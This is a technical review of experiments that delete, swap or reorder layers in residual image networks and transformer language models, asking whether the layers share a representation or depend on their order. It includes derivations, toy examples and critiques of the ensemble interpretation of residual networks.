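# Swapping and Deleting Layers to Test Whether a Neural Network's Layers Share a Representation or Depend on Their Order

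## What swapping or deleting a layer can test

In a layer deletion or swapping experiment, a researcher removes one layer of a trained neural network or runs its layers in a different order, then measures how much worse the output becomes. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the layers can't adapt to the change. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this with image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, and later researchers have done it with language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

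A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called a vector, multiplies it by weights, applies a nonlinear function and produces another vector. In an image classifier, the first vector holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each category. A language model starts with text split into pieces called tokens and ends with a probability for each token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately, and normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers. In this report, "layer" means that whole repeated unit, which much of the literature calls a block.

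Researchers have drawn two different conclusions from mild damage. One is that the layers share a representation, so each can use the output of any other. The other is that the layers work more or less independently, so none needs a particular result from another. They take heavy damage as a sign that the layers form a sequence, with later steps building on earlier ones. But a network can have a shared representation without independent layers, or the reverse.

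### Plain stacks and residual stacks

In a plain stack, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Three layers compute

y = f3(f2(f1(x))).

The image classifiers AlexNet and VGG have this form. If f2 is removed, f3 receives f1(x), a kind of vector it never received in training. The vector may also have the wrong length. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had to give every layer of their VGG network the same width, 128 channels, so that they could remove any layer. Equal length is not enough, because nothing ties the seventeenth number in f1's output to the seventeenth number in f2's output. Shuffling the numbers that pass from f1 to f2, and shuffling f2's input weights to match, would leave the network's function exactly the same. Each junction in a plain stack can therefore have its own encoding. Removing a layer both eliminates that layer's computation and gives the next layer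 its input in the wrong encoding.

A residual layer has a connection that carries its input forward unchanged, and the layer only adds to it:

x_next = x + g(x).

The added part g(x) is the layer's update. Deleting the layer then naturally means setting the update to zero, so that x passes on unchanged. The next layer still gets a vector of the right length in familiar coordinates, because its usual input is x plus g(x). Veit and colleagues define deletion this way. A few layers in residual image networks shrink the image and so cannot pass their input on unchanged. For those layers, Veit and colleagues remove the update and keep the resizing step.

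For two residual layers, A followed by B, the output written out in full is

x + g_A(x) + g_B(x + g_A(x)).

Deleting A leaves x + g_B(x). Layer B now runs on x alone, so the output loses both A's contribution and any part of B's update that depended on it.

The usual vocabulary for transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which uses the term "residual stream" for the running vector to which every layer adds its update. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" by adding a vector to it, which stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The stream can have thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use different subspaces (sets of directions) and never interact.

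In the same framework, the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating all the matrices that read from it and write to it does not change the model's behaviour. "The same direction" therefore has a meaning only between layers of one network. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. They leave normalisation out of this analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

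### The interventions

The table shows what happens to a five-layer network under each intervention. The numbers are the layers' original positions.

| Intervention | Layers that run, in order |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Deletion of layer 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Interchange of layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 |
| Replacement of layer 3 by layer 4 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 |
| Reordering (one example) | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
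| Parallel running of layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, then 3 and 4 on the same input, then 5 |

Deletion is also called skipping, dropping or zero ablation. It differs from mean ablation, which replaces the layer's update with its average update. In an interchange, two layers trade positions and each still runs once. If the layers are neighbours, this is called an adjacent swap. In a replacement, one layer's weights are copied into another's position, so the first layer runs twice and the second does not run. Reordering covers any larger change of sequence, such as running a block of layers in reverse order.

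Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, pair every swap of adjacent layers with a deletion of the layer that the swap moved later. If the swap gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the matching deletion gives 1, 2, 4, 5. The two versions differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4, so comparing them tests whether a layer is useful in the wrong place.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses each intervention to test a different property. Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for another, interchange tests whether two layers commute (that is, give the same result in either order), and deletion tests how much a layer contributes when all the others are kept. The three tests can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of layers. Unlike interchange, replacement has a direction, because copying layer 4 over layer 3 is a different operation from copying layer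 3 over layer 4. Garcia measures both directions and keeps the worse result.

Larger reorderings require a measure of how scrambled the sequence is. Veit, Wilber and Belongie swap a growing number of randomly chosen pairs and compute Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for the original order and −1 for the exact reverse. They can only swap layers whose vectors have the same dimensions. Transformers are more convenient because every layer has the same shape.

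### Measures of damage

For image classifiers, the standard measure is classification error, the share of test images the network labels wrongly. Language models allow finer measures because each prediction is a probability distribution over tokens.

Agreement of the top prediction is the share of positions at which the altered model and the original rank the same token first. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the full distributions. If the original model gives token y the probability p(y) and the altered model gives it q(y), then

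KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the altered model takes probability away from tokens that the original favoured.

Either of these two measures can change a lot while the other changes little or not at all. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top prediction flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the top prediction stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23. An altered network can therefore agree with the original on most top predictions and still be much less confident in them.

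Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

Classification error and perplexity compare the altered network's output with the correct labels or the actual text, while agreement and KL divergence compare it with the original network's output. An altered classifier can change its answer on many images and still have the same error if it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces, but its agreement with the original would fall. Garcia uses KL divergence for replacement and interchange but perplexity for deletion, so the raw numbers for deletion are not on the same scale as those for the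 two swaps. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) mostly reports scores on standard question sets, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model's score.

All of these measures are taken at the end of the network, after every later layer has had its effect. The layers can also be tested directly. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) includes code that runs two components, A and B, in both orders on the same batch of inputs X and computes the size of A(B(X)) − B(A(X)). That number is zero only if the two components commute on those inputs, regardless of how later layers affect the difference.

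### Common representation and sequential dependence

Two layers share a representation when they read and write the same information in the same directions of the residual stream. For example, if one layer writes "this word is a verb" along a certain direction, the other reads it from that direction and would use the same direction to write it. A later layer depends sequentially on an earlier one when it needs what the earlier layer wrote to produce useful output, so the earlier layer must run first.

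Layers can share a representation and still depend on their order, just as clerks who all write in English may still have to wait for each other's work. Normalisation aside, a layer can depend on an earlier one only if it reads some direction in which the earlier one writes. Strong dependence therefore requires at least that much common coding between the two layers, so evidence that order matters is not evidence against a shared representation.

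*Functional Depth Is Learned*, a 2026 paper on transformers, gives dependence a definition that does not rely on swapping. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) splits a later layer's update into a part that it would produce whatever the earlier layer did and a part that it would not. In the notation above, the dependent part for layers A and B is

δ = g_B(x + g_A(x)) − g_B(x).

The two layers are merely in sequence if δ is zero and "coordinate", in the paper's term, if it is not. δ will almost never be exactly zero in a real network, so its size is what matters. Even a large δ is not enough for sequential dependence in the full sense, because removing A may change B's update a great deal without affecting the answer.

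Sun and colleagues test separately, among other things, whether layers use the same representation space, whether the middle layers all perform the same function, and whether order matters. They initially hypothesized that residual connections encourage layers to share a space during training, and that nothing comparable does so in a plain stack of layers. To test for a shared space, they skip layers or swap neighbouring ones. For example, layer 6 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model normally receives the output of layer 5. The researchers feed it the output of layer 4 instead and see whether the model breaks down.

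Tolerance of deletion is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it may look. In a residual network, layer 5 only adds an update to layer 4's output, so the outputs of the two layers are largely the same vector. If the update is, say, a twentieth of the length of that vector, deleting it changes layer 6's input by only a twentieth. Layer 6 might well tolerate that even if layer 5's update used a representation that no other layer could use. The same doubt applies to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which takes the tolerance of residual image networks for deletion as strong support for the view that adjacent layers encode similar representations. Tolerance of deletion directly shows only that the rest of the network can do without the update, which may have been redundant or just small.

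A swap that does less harm than the matching deletion is better evidence of a shared representation. The displaced layer has received an unfamiliar input and still written something that later layers could use, which would be hard to explain if every layer had a private code. Lad and colleagues find this pattern in the middle layers of the language models they study. They suggest that some operations may commute, but say that this needs further experiments. The result supports little more than that tentative conclusion about order. It is somewhat stronger evidence about coding, though only for the part of the stream that the displaced layer writes to.

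Modularity is a further property. A modular network would divide into parts with separate jobs, so removing one part would abolish one ability and leave the rest intact. Lad and colleagues contrast the circuit hypothesis, in which components have specialised roles and form distinct pathways, with the view that layers gradually refine a single prediction through overlapping computations. Low average damage after a deletion does not favour the circuit hypothesis, because an ensemble whose members all do the same job would also show it. This is close to how Veit and colleagues interpret their residual image networks. Finding modules would require recording which abilities each deletion harms, because a single figure for error or perplexity averages over those differences. Modules also need not coincide with layers, since a specialised pathway could run through a few components in each of several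 layers.

### First-order effects of each intervention

Some algebra shows why the interventions differ in severity even on the same pair of layers. Take neighbouring layers A and B and an input x. Write g_A and g_B for the updates that each would produce from x itself. Let J_B be the Jacobian of B's update, the matrix that turns a small change v in B's input into the resulting change in its update, J_B v. It measures B's sensitivity. If A's update is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, then

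g_B(x + g_A) ≈ g_B + J_B g_A.

The output after A and then B is therefore about

x + g_A + g_B + J_B g_A.

The last term is the first-order version of δ, the part of B's update that exists because A ran first.

Deleting A leaves x + g_B, so the network loses g_A + J_B g_A, or (I + J_B) g_A, where I is the identity matrix. The first term, g_A, is A's own update, and the second, J_B g_A, is B's response to it. The other interventions work out in the same way.

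| Intervention | Altered output, approximately | Original minus altered |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | x + g_B | (I + J_B) g_A |
| Replace A by B | x + 2 g_B + J_B g_B | (I + J_B)(g_A − g_B) |
| Interchange A and B | x + g_A + g_B + J_A g_B | J_B g_A − J_A g_B |
| Run A and B in parallel, adding both updates | x + g_A + g_B | J_B g_A |

Replacing layer A with a copy of layer B does little damage if the two would make nearly the same update. If their updates differ, the network loses all of A's contribution and gets B's twice, which can be worse than deleting A.

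Swapping layers A and B keeps both of their updates, so the updates cancel when the altered output is subtracted from the original. Only the interaction terms remain, which are how B responds to A minus how A would respond to B. This is the main reason swapping two layers often changes the output less than deleting one. The cancellation does not require the two layers to be similar.

The smaller the layers' updates, the less a swap changes the output compared with a deletion. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) carries out this expansion for the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer, with an explicit step size in front of each update. Each update is proportional to the step size, but reversing their order changes the output in proportion to its square. Halving every update therefore roughly halves the effect of a deletion and cuts the effect of a swap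 to a quarter. For this reason alone, swapping layers should look harmless next to deleting them in a deep network where each layer adds only a little.

The size of the interaction terms depends on the Jacobians. The spectral norm of J_B is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input change. Garcia estimates this norm for every layer of two 24-layer language models, using small changes to the input on ten prompts per layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm is close to 18 for the first layer, between 1.06 and 1.47 for layers 4 to 11 (counting from zero), and between 0.75 and 0.92 for layers 14 to 20. In Pythia-410M, it stays between about 1.05 and 1.53 in layers 6 to 12, then rises unevenly to 12.3 at the end.

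A norm around 1 allows an interaction term as large as the update that caused it, and a norm of 12 allows one twelve times as large. So for most of these layers, we can't conclude that interchange must be mild because Jacobians are small. The norm is only an upper bound, though, reached when A's update points in the direction that the layer amplifies most, which it may not. The two interaction terms can also cancel. Garcia measures a smaller effect for interchange than for replacement in the pretrained models, and attributes part of the gap to such cancellation.

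Cancellation weakens the inference from an interchange test. If swapping layers A and B does no harm, J_B g_A − J_A g_B is about zero, but J_B g_A alone, the dependence of B on A, can be arbitrarily large. For example, if two identical layers each double their input, a starting value of 1 becomes 4 in either order. Yet the later layer adds 2, when it would have added only 1 if it had received the original input. If the layers run in parallel, with both updates added to the starting value, the result is 3.

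Garcia uses interchange to choose layers for removal, arguing that if two layers commute, the cross term g_B(x + g_A(x)) − g_B(x) must be small, so the two updates nearly add and the weaker layer can be removed with limited damage. Garcia presents this as a heuristic with empirical support but no formal guarantee, and notes that the converse fails because two weak layers may not commute and may still both be dispensable. The doubling example shows that layers can also commute when the cross term is not small. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* shows in its equations that, in general, the effect of reversing two components does not determine the effect of running them in parallel. The parallel run tests more directly whether B depends on A, since it removes J_B g_A and leaves the rest of the first-order expression unchanged.

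All four expressions describe the stream immediately after the two layers. The difference then passes through every later layer before reaching the output, and those layers can shrink or enlarge it. Later components may also offset the damage, which researchers call self-repair. A measured KL divergence therefore reflects both the size of the original difference and how later layers changed it.

### A stream of three numbers

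A residual stream with three coordinates (a, b, c), starting at (1, 0, 0), is enough to distinguish the cases. Each of the two layers adds one coordinate to another.

In the first network, a chain, layer A adds a to b and layer B adds b to c. In an independent pair, A adds a to b and B adds a to c. In a redundant pair, both layers add a to b, and the output depends only on whether b exceeds 0.5. A weak chain is the chain with both updates multiplied by 0.1.

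| Network | A then B | B then A | A deleted | B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Independent pair | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Redundant pair | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Weak chain | (1, 0.1, 0.01) | (1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.1, 0) |

In the chain, if B runs before A, coordinate b holds nothing for B to read, so c stays at zero. Swapping the layers does exactly as much damage as deleting B. Yet the layers share a representation, because A writes to coordinate b and B reads it with the same meaning. The swap fails because B depends on A's output. That dependence requires a shared coordinate, so the failed swap is not evidence that the layers use different representations.

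The two independent layers give the same result in either order. Deleting either one still harms the output, because each supplies something the other does not. Without A, for example, the value of b is lost. Both layers can therefore be necessary even when swapping them does no harm.

Two layers can be swapped without changing the output even if they share no representation. Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and starts at (1, 0, 1, 0). Layer A copies the first coordinate into the second, and layer B copies the third into the fourth. The order doesn't affect the result because the two layers read and write entirely different coordinates, which also means they have no encoding in common.

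With the redundant pair, deleting either layer or swapping the two leaves the answer unchanged, because one copy of a in b is enough to pass the threshold of 0.5. Deleting both layers leaves b at zero and flips the answer. Testing one layer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, when at least one is necessary. The result also depends on the measure, since a thresholded answer, like a top prediction, can stay the same when b changes. If the output were instead a probability that rose with b, deleting one layer would lower b from 2 to 1 and produce a nonzero KL divergence.

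The weak chain has the same structure as the chain, and everything in c still depends on A running before B. But the two scalings multiply, so a swap now changes c by 0.01, on a stream whose total length is about 1. Deleting A changes the stream by about 0.1, ten times as much. An experimenter who looked only at the size of the disturbance would see that the swap changes the stream by one per cent and might well call the layers independent, even though the swap has removed c completely. Whether that loss affects the output depends on the layers that follow. If one of them multiplies c by 100, the swap makes a difference of a full unit, and if none of them uses c, the swap doesn't change the output.

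## Deleting and reordering layers in residual image networks

Veit and colleagues tested residual networks (ResNets) that classify images. Their main network has 110 layers by the usual count, which includes every convolution separately. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image. The network has 54 blocks, each made of two convolutions and the residual connection around them. The researchers deleted and moved whole blocks, so a block corresponds to a "layer" in a language model.

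Each block passes its input through batch normalisation, a ReLU and a convolution, then through the same three steps again, and adds the result to the original input. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, batch normalisation rescales each feature to roughly zero mean and unit variance across the images processed together. At test time, it uses averages stored from training.

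Veit and colleagues trained the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, where guessing gives an error of 90 per cent. They also trained a 200-layer, 66-block network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They trained both in the standard way, without stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training, so neither network had ever run with a block missing. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, a plain stack of layers, on CIFAR-10.

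### Deleting blocks

The first experiment removed one block at a time. In the VGG network, deleting any layer raised the error to chance level. In the 110-layer residual network, which has an error of 6.10 per cent when intact, most deletions made no noticeable difference.

The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which halve the height and width of the image grid and double the number of features at each position. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer ResNet as three stages of 18 blocks, with a downsampling block at the start of each new stage. Removing a downsampling block's update had a modest effect on CIFAR-10, even though Veit and colleagues kept the resizing step. The ImageNet network gave similar results, but its downsampling blocks tended to matter more.

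In the second experiment, Veit and colleagues deleted up to 20 randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, reaching around 20 per cent after ten deletions. They call the loss up to that point slight, though the error had roughly tripled, and they report a severe drop in performance by 20 deletions. So removing almost any single block does little harm, but removing ten does much more. Either the blocks can compensate for each other, or each contributes too little to notice until several are missing.

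### Reordering blocks

In the third experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks. Kendall's tau, their measure of the reordering, depends on how many of all possible pairs keep their original order:

τ = (pairs in the original order − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

A network with 54 blocks has 1,431 pairs of blocks. Swapping two blocks five places apart reverses the order of nine pairs, which are the swapped pair itself and the eight pairs made up of one swapped block and one of the four blocks in between. This lowers τ from 1 to about 0.987.

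The error rose smoothly as τ fell from 1 to 0.84. Veit and colleagues found this surprising, because a reordered network sends data through sequences of blocks that never occurred in training. But even the most scrambled network in the experiment, with a τ of 0.84, had only 8 per cent of its pairs of blocks reversed.

Downsampling blocks also stayed in place, and blocks from different stages could not swap positions because their dimensions differ. If the three stages have 18 blocks each, 972 of the 1,431 pairs of blocks, about two thirds, span two stages and always kept their order. Veit and colleagues describe the reordering as moving high-level transformations before low-level ones, but their experiment could do this only within a stage, so it gives no evidence about running a block from the last stage before one from the first.

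### The unraveled view

Veit and colleagues explain the results by rewriting the network as a collection of paths, which they call the unraveled view. Take three blocks with updates g1, g2 and g3 and an input x. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

y = x + g1(x) + g2(x + g1(x)) + g3(x + g1(x) + g2(x + g1(x))).

At each block, data can go through the update or around it along the residual connection. A path specifies which of the two happens at every block. If 1 means "through" and 0 means "around", the path 101 goes through the first block, around the second and through the third. Three blocks allow eight paths, from 000 to 111, and n blocks allow 2^n.

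Deleting the second block removes the four paths with a 1 in the middle (010, 011, 110 and 111) and leaves the other four. In general, each block lies on half of the paths, so deleting one of n blocks leaves 2^(n−1) paths. A plain stack has only the path 111, so deleting any layer breaks that path. Veit and colleagues take this as a first explanation of why VGG fails and the residual network does not. They then liken the paths to an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are combined, because an ensemble's performance also declines gradually as members are removed.

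The number of paths cannot fully explain the results. Every block lies on half of the paths, so if only their number mattered, every deletion would do the same damage, but deleting downsampling blocks does more damage than deleting others. The number of paths also falls much faster than performance. Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, about one in a thousand. (Veit and colleagues give about one in a million, an arithmetic error.) For the paths to explain the results, some must matter far more than others, and Veit and colleagues argue that the short ones do.

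### Path lengths and gradients

The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through rather than around. In a network with 54 blocks, the average length is 27, and more than 95 per cent of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues measured gradients to find out which path lengths matter in training. A gradient describes how a small change in some quantity would change the network's error. Training computes gradients backwards from the output and uses them to adjust the weights. Over a long chain of steps, a gradient can shrink almost to nothing, which is called the vanishing gradient problem.

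The researchers ran a batch of images forward through a whole trained network. During the backward pass, they chose k blocks at random and let the gradient pass only through the updates of those blocks and only along the residual connections of the others. This isolated one path of length k, and they recorded the size of the gradient that reached the input. They took 1,000 measurements for each length.

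The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers, at two convolutions per block), which they call the effective paths. These make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths.

The multiplication assumes that the gradients of different paths add up at full strength. But gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel, so the product is an upper limit on the combined contribution of paths of a given length. The exponential decline for single paths is therefore better supported than the exact range from 5 to 17.

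Deletion also removes a smaller share of short paths than of long ones. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a share C(n−d, k) / C(n, k) of the paths of length k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. For 54 blocks, this formula from Veit and colleagues gives the following shares.

| Blocks deleted | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 17 | Length 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
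| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

This fits the overall change in error better than the total number of paths does. It still doesn't explain the downsampling blocks, because the formula treats all blocks alike.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch of images, so no path could be longer than 23 blocks, and the average length was 11.5. The error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. A network can therefore be trained to this accuracy without long paths. This is weaker evidence about whether blocks depend on each other, because 23 blocks still ran one after another in every batch.

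Veit and colleagues repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training and so might make them less dependent on each other. This network was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary one, so ordinary training had already produced most of the tolerance. The improvement seemed confined to the downsampling blocks.

### Nonlinear blocks and separate paths

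In the published NIPS reviews of the paper by Veit and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the unraveled view is mathematically accurate only if the blocks are linear. Here, a function is linear if applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. A ReLU is not linear. Applied to 2 + (−1), it gives 1, but applied to 2 and −1 separately, it gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

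Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, make the same objection. Two blocks would give four separate paths only if g2(x + g1(x)) split into g2(x) + g2(g1(x)), which it doesn't, because g2 is nonlinear. They conclude that the second block never operates independently of the first block's result, and that a network of n blocks combines n + 1 sub-networks rather than 2^n. A network of 54 blocks would then combine 55 sub-networks, the last of which runs through the whole network. This weakens the case for calling the sub-networks "shallow" as well as the case for calling the network an "ensemble".

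Wu and colleagues keep a version of the ensemble view by defining depth in terms of training. If a gradient can pass through only 17 blocks before it vanishes, the last sub-network cannot train any block further back, and those earlier blocks act as fixed preprocessing for it. Wu and colleagues call a network much deeper than this limit "over-deepened", and report that their own shallower, wider residual networks outperform a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

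They also repeated the gradient measurement. Long paths had much smaller gradients than short ones in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and in 101- and 152-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. In Model A, one of their own wider networks, the gradients were more nearly equal across path lengths. Residual connections alone therefore do not guarantee that short paths dominate.

There are two partial replies to the objection about linearity. The first concerns gradients. Another of the conference reviewers pointed out that the gradient, unlike the output, does have the form of a sum over exponentially many paths. Let J1 and J2 be the Jacobians of the two updates. The Jacobian of the two blocks together is

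(I + J2)(I + J1) = I + J1 + J2 + J2 J1,

with one term for each of the four paths. This is exact, because matrices are linear. But J2 has to be computed at the second block's actual input, x + g1(x), so deleting the first block changes J2 as well. The decomposition justifies measuring gradients by path length in an intact network. It does not justify treating the remaining paths as unchanged after a deletion.

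The second reply comes from Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*. They multiply every update by a factor λ, so that g_i = λF_i, and expand the output of n blocks in powers of λ:

x + λ Σ F_i(x) + λ² Σ F'_j(x) F_i(x) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The first sum covers all single blocks, and the second covers all pairs in which block i comes before block j. F'_j is the Jacobian of F_j. The formula extends the first-order expression for two layers to any number of layers, and it holds for nonlinear blocks. Its terms differ from the paths of the unraveled view, however. A pair contributes F'_j(x) F_i(x), which is block j's linear response to block i's update, where the unraveled view has F_j(F_i(x)). Terms for three or more blocks involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. Dherin and Munn present the theorem as verifying the ensemble view, but acknowledge that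 the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters.

The expansion also shows how the dependence between any two blocks can be very small while the total across all pairs is considerable. Suppose λ is 1/n, a value that Dherin and Munn derive to keep the output from exploding in deep networks. With 54 blocks, each pair has a weight of 1/2,916, but all 1,431 pairs together have a weight of 0.49, compared with 1 for all the single-block terms together. Dherin and Munn get higher test accuracy with λ closer to 1/√n, which shrinks the pair terms less.

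Reordering the blocks does not change the first sum, and it changes the second only for pairs whose order is reversed, which are the pairs Kendall's tau counts. If updates are small, damage should therefore increase gradually as tau falls, whether or not the network is an ensemble, so the smooth curve in the reordering experiment is weak evidence for Veit and colleagues' interpretation. One of the conference reviewers also thought that reordering gave the ensemble claim too little support.

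### Depth during training

Veit and colleagues measured path gradients in a fully trained network, but drew a conclusion about training as a whole. One reviewer noted that a gradient can be small because a layer has already finished learning, and suggested plotting gradients over the course of training.

The effective depth may well change during training. According to Wu and colleagues, Littwin and Wolf (2016) showed theoretically in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that residual networks behave as ensembles whose depth grows as training progresses. Wu and colleagues describe a similar process informally. The first block gets large gradients through a short path and settles early. The second block's input depends partly on the first, so it can't easily settle until the first has, and the third can't easily settle until both have. Each sub-network that settles is deeper than the one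 before. On this account, "relatively shallow" describes a stage of training as much as a type of network. There is also a kind of sequential dependence, since later blocks learn to work with the outputs earlier blocks have settled on.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explain why such a network would start out shallow. They calculate the variance of the residual stream before training, when the weights are random. With batch normalisation inside each block, every update has a variance of about 1, so the stream's variance grows by about 1 per block. Block ℓ therefore contributes only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the stream's variance just after it, or about 2 per cent for the fiftieth block. Without normalisation, each update has the same variance as the stream it is added to, so every block contributes half. De and Smith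 note that Veit and colleagues observed that short paths dominate but did not identify the cause.

### Small updates as a rival explanation

Veit and colleagues write that residual networks are "not strict ensembles" but behave like them. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as an ensemble, and one reviewer complained that the paper never defines the term. The members of an ensemble are ordinarily separate models, and any subset of them still makes a reasonable ensemble, but the paths of a residual network share their weights and train together.

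Another reviewer offered a simpler explanation, that the networks tolerate deletion because each block's update is small compared with the sum of all the updates, and had confirmed this in their own experiments. The reviewer argued that if "ensemble" is broad enough to include that case, calling the networks ensembles is not very informative. The experiments also don't rule out an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way.

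Chang and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and compared the length of each block's update with the length of its input. The updates were tiny except in the first block of each stage. They use this to explain why deleting a block usually does little harm and why shuffling should have only a moderate effect. They add that the pattern is consistent with iterative refinement, the view that successive blocks improve an estimate of the same features.

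The size of a block's update explains why deleting most blocks does little damage and also why deleting a few does much more, whereas the path count explains only the first. Downsampling blocks, whose deletion does the most damage, come first in their stages, where Chang and colleagues find the large updates. This is the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations, although downsampling blocks also differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as by changing the image size.

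A small update can still carry information that later blocks need, as in the weak chain described earlier. But after deleting one block from these networks, the later blocks evidently do not usually magnify the loss enough to change many classifications.

The deletion results do rule out one kind of dependence. The reviewer who proposed the small-update explanation observed that a block could add the same constant vector to every input without harming the network, if later blocks adapted to it during training. Deleting the block would then remove the constant and disrupt everything after it. Since most deletions do no noticeable harm, the later blocks can't depend on large constants like this.

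*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers a different kind of evidence for the ensemble view. It describes residual networks in which each block adds the updates of several functions. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42 per cent on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 per cent. Most of the depth is therefore unnecessary for this accuracy. But a network trained to be shallow may learn a different solution, so the result does not establish how the 110-layer networks reach that accuracy. An 8-layer version with 23 functions per block had a higher error, 7.37 per cent, so some sequential steps seem to help even on this task.

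### What the VGG comparison isolates

The VGG network lacks residual connections, but it also differs from the residual network in other ways that could affect how it responds when a layer is deleted.

One difference between VGG and the residual network is depth. Deleting a layer from VGG removes one of 15 layers, while deleting a block from the residual network removes one of 54 blocks. Chang and colleagues found that in residual networks of different depths, the average size of an update is roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. Part of the residual network's resilience may therefore come from its depth. A residual network about as deep as VGG would have fewer blocks with larger updates, so each deletion would probably do more damage.

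Normalisation may also differ between the two networks. Veit and colleagues write that a layer in an ordinary feed-forward network is typically a convolution followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, but they do not explicitly say whether their VGG network used batch normalisation. Even if it did, normalisation would not have the same effect as in the residual network, where it acts inside the block and, by De and Smith's calculation, keeps the update small compared with the stream. A plain stack like VGG has no separate stream.

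Deleting a layer also changes the statistics of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, by different amounts in the two networks. When a residual block with a small update is removed, the next block's input keeps nearly the same mean and variance, so the averages stored by batch normalisation still fit. When a VGG layer is removed, the next layer receives a different layer's output, and its scale may be wrong as well as its encoding. We therefore can't tell from VGG's collapse how much of the damage comes from losing the layer's computation and how much from the mismatch, or conclude that VGG's layers depend more on each other's results than the residual network's blocks do.

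De and Smith trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, multiplying each block's update by a learnable factor that started at 1. Training failed at 100 and 1,000 layers, but the 16-layer network reached 93.0 per cent accuracy, close to the 93.5 per cent of the version with batch normalisation. A closer comparison would involve deleting blocks from both 16-layer networks, and layers from plain networks of the same depth with and without normalisation. This would separate the effect of the residual connections from the effects of normalisation and depth.

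## Refinement of the same features as an explanation

Small updates explain why residual networks tolerate most deletions, but not why training would produce a long series of small changes. One answer is that the blocks keep improving an estimate of the same features. The evidence begins with highway networks, a slightly older design in which each layer learns how much of its input to change.

### Closing the gates of a highway network

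A highway layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x.

H(x) is a newly computed vector, and T(x) is a gate, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector. Where the gate is near 0, the layer copies the old number. Where it is near 1, the layer replaces the old number with the new one. The gate depends on the input, so the same layer can treat two images differently. Rearranging the formula gives

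y = x + T(x) · (H(x) − x),

which is a residual layer with the update T(x) · (H(x) − x). Setting every gate in a layer to 0 therefore deletes the layer in the same sense as in a residual network.

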